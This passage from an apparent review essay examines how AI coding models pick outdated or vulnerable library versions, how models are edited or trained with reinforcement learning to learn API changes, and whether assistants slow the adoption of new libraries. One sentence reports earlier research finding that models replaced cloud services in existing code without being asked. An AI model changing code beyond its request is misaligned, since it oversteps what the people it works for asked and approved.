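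The models also tended to choose the same versions. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. An old release has had years to spread through tutorials and project files, so it appears far more often in training data than one published a month before the cutoff. A later cutoff alone may therefore not lead a model to choose newer versions.

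Old library versions can be insecure. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability. That range probably overstates how often the models themselves chose vulnerable versions, because when a model gave no version, the researchers' software assumed the newest release, and the count includes those releases. GPT-5.4 gave a version 95% of the time, so its figure of 46% is more informative. The researchers also selected only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a flaw matters only if the program uses the affected part.

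Most of these vulnerabilities were already public before the models' cutoffs. The models had presumably read about many of them but could not reliably connect a warning with a version number. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid vulnerable versions didn't help. The share of its tasks with a vulnerability rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving it a list of the safest recent versions reduced the share to 15%.

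The same list solved most of the compatibility problems. On a second set of tasks with ready-made tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs passed 7% of the time with the versions it had chosen and 46% with the versions on the list. Most of the failures happened during installation. Wang and colleagues ran the tests on Python 3.12, which no longer includes a component that many older libraries need to install. The model had chosen versions that worked together on an older Python. On Python 3.10, 88% of its programs installed and passed an automatic check of their function calls, compared with 22% on Python 3.12.

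These results come from an instruction that required models to name versions. When the researchers asked for an ordinary list of required libraries instead, GPT-5.4 named a version 6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 15% of the time. When no version is named, the installer fetches the newest release. This avoids old versions, but the newest release may be incompatible with the model's code. For example, a script that calls `load` will fail if the installer fetches version 3 of tabkit.

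Agents also choose which tools to use. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study for the research firm Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as to add a database. They argue that the agent's choices matter more than a chatbot's suggestions because the agent installs the tool and writes code for it. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, the agent picked Stripe for payments in 64 of 70 cases and GitHub Actions for automatic testing and release in 152 of 162.

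Popular tools are often good ones, and human programmers might choose them just as often, so such concentration isn't evidence of old knowledge. Amplifying's *claude code picks* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as favouring established tools and Opus 4.6 as favouring newer ones, although Amplifying lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both. How often a model chooses new tools therefore depends on more than how recent its knowledge is, and an update loop that added only knowledge might not change its choices much.

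### Putting library changes into the weights

Looking up documentation and running code both leave the old knowledge in place, so the model has to correct itself each time. Lin and colleagues tried to change the knowledge directly, comparing ten methods for editing small models (1.3 to 3 billion weights) so that the models would replace more than 70 deprecated functions with current ones. For example, a model that wrote PyTorch's `torch.svd` had to learn to write `torch.linalg.svd`.

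The library developers had deprecated all of these functions before the cutoffs of two of the three models. These two models could have learned the replacements in training, but still wrote the old names in the test cases. A similar puzzle arises in ALAS, which trained a model on recent Python features that the model may already have seen.

The best of the ten methods was AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that gives more trainable parameters to the most important parts of the network. It trained the model on a single line of code for 30 passes, which took about five seconds. The edited models nearly always wrote the new function in the example they had trained on, but about half of their unrelated function calls also changed.

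Lin and colleagues reduced this damage by training fewer layers. They gave each layer *i* an importance score for each function,

S*ᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ*ⱼ* *g*²*ᵢⱼ*

where *n* is the number of trainable weights in the layer and *gᵢⱼ* is the gradient of the loss on the new function's name with respect to weight *j*. A high score means that small changes to the layer would strongly affect whether the model writes that name. Some layers scored highly for every function, so the researchers assumed that these held general knowledge and left them alone. They trained only layers with high scores for the function in question, and called the method AdaLoRA-L.

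The results for the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder include ReplaceAPI, a rival method that requires no training. It searches the model's output for deprecated names, replaces them with the new ones from a list, and has the model finish the line again.

| Test | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L | ReplaceAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New function in the original example | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| New function in a reworded example | 89.5% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
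| New function in different code | 71.4% | 74.3% | 97.2% |
| Unrelated calls left unchanged | 49.2% | 88.1% | 99.2% |

Restricting the layers helped. On a general programming test, AdaLoRA lowered one model's score from 46.9% to 36.6%, while AdaLoRA-L lowered it only to 46.3%.

The simple list did better still on different code, which is closest to what a programmer needs. Lin and colleagues argue that editing also teaches the model which inputs the new function takes. In the original example, AdaLoRA-L matched the whole correct line 64% of the time and ReplaceAPI 23%, but AdaLoRA-L had trained on that line. In different code, the figures were 21% and 23%, so the edited model had mostly learned the new function's name. An exact match is a strict test, since other inputs might also be valid. ReplaceAPI took about twice as long per answer as the edited model, because it has to generate part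 of the code twice.

These results are also for one edit at a time. A month of software releases could require hundreds of edits, and in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, learning twenty new facts in a row was enough to damage the models.

Another approach is to train the model to follow documentation better, so that it doesn't need a new edit for every change. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,000 real changes from the release notes of data science libraries. For each change, GPT-4 wrote a matching pair of programs, one for the old version and one for the new, and human experts checked them. The model had to write the new program from the old one and a description of the change.

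The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. Code that was not valid Python earned −2. Valid code earned 3.5*s* − 1.5, where *s* is its similarity to the correct program on a scale from 0 to 1, so an answer with a similarity of 0.8 earned 1.3. With one of the two learning algorithms they tried, this partial credit improved the model's test score by 7.4 points, while rewarding only perfect matches improved it by 1.1. That algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same task, so it learns nothing when they all fail and earn the same reward.

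They then tested the models on invented changes to real libraries, with the description of each change in the prompt. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with the better of the two algorithms.

| Training | Invented changes | General programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (ReCode) | 78.7% | 81.7% |

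The trained model did better than an untrained version with 32 billion weights, which scored 75.7%. A second model, from DeepSeek, gained 4.5 points with ReCode and lost 5.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

ReCode improves a model's ability to use a description of library changes in its prompt, a skill that should remain useful when the next library changes. The model still needs the description, so the training does not store the changes in its weights in any useful sense. For software, training this skill looks better than editing functions one by one, if the model can find the documentation. Today's leading models may already have much of this skill, so they could gain less.

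### Whether models hold back new libraries

Models also influence the code that later models learn from. In 2021 *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, warned that such a model might entrench popular packages, have no information about new ones and suggest deprecated functions. If programmers then use fewer new libraries, they publish less code that uses them, and the next model has fewer examples to learn from.

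If models copy past usage, this only slows the spread of new libraries, but if they exaggerate the popularity of common ones, it can stop that spread. As an illustration, suppose that programmers working alone would pick a certain new library 60% of the time, and that AI assistants make half of all choices. If the assistants pick the library in proportion to its current share of public code, that share rises from zero to 30% after one round of training, 45% after two and 52.5% after three, and gradually approaches 60%. If they always pick whichever library is more common, the new one stays at 30% permanently.

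There is some evidence of exaggeration. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models consistently favoured well-established libraries over alternatives that were quickly gaining users, and preferred Python for tasks where other languages might be better. According to *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), models succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks, which gives programmers a practical reason to stay with them. Earlier research cited in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that models replaced cloud services in existing code without being asked.

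AI assistants may also reduce the income of open-source libraries. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that programmers who work through an assistant have less direct contact with the people who make the libraries. Many open-source projects depend on that contact for income, for example when visitors to the documentation become paying customers. If they lose that income, their developers have less reason to write the documentation that models need. The decline of Stack Overflow has already removed another source of information for models.

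*Who is using AI to code?* (2025), however, found that programmers who used AI began using more libraries that were new to them and more new combinations of libraries. This is consistent with the studies of models' preferences, because an assistant can make an unfamiliar library much easier to try once a programmer has named it, and still suggest the familiar one when the programmer leaves the choice open. The finding is also weak evidence that recently released libraries are gaining users, since a library that is new to one programmer may be old and popular.

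Newer models may behave differently again. Opus 4.6's preference for newer tools suggests that developers can change these habits, as does the tendency of recent Claude models to write their own code more often instead of adopting an existing tool. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote their own code in about 21% of cases, compared with 11% to 14% for earlier models. This shift could leave both old and new libraries with fewer users.

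The balance probably depends on who chooses the libraries. When programmers name the libraries to use, AI can help new ones spread. As agents make more of these choices, their defaults will matter more. None of these studies followed new libraries from release to see whether AI assistants changed how many people adopted them, which would be the most direct test.

An update loop that trains on whatever public code it finds could make the problem worse, because AI assistants wrote much of that code and repeated their old preferences in it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites an estimate that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions from American contributors at the end of 2024.

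But in programming, a model could also write examples to make up for the shortage. A loop could take the release notes for tabkit 3, have a model write many programs that use `open_table` and `stream`, run them against the new version, and train only on those that work. Experts checked the examples for ReCode by hand, and running the code could replace part of that work. Somebody would still have to write tests for what the programs should do and decide which new libraries are worth teaching.
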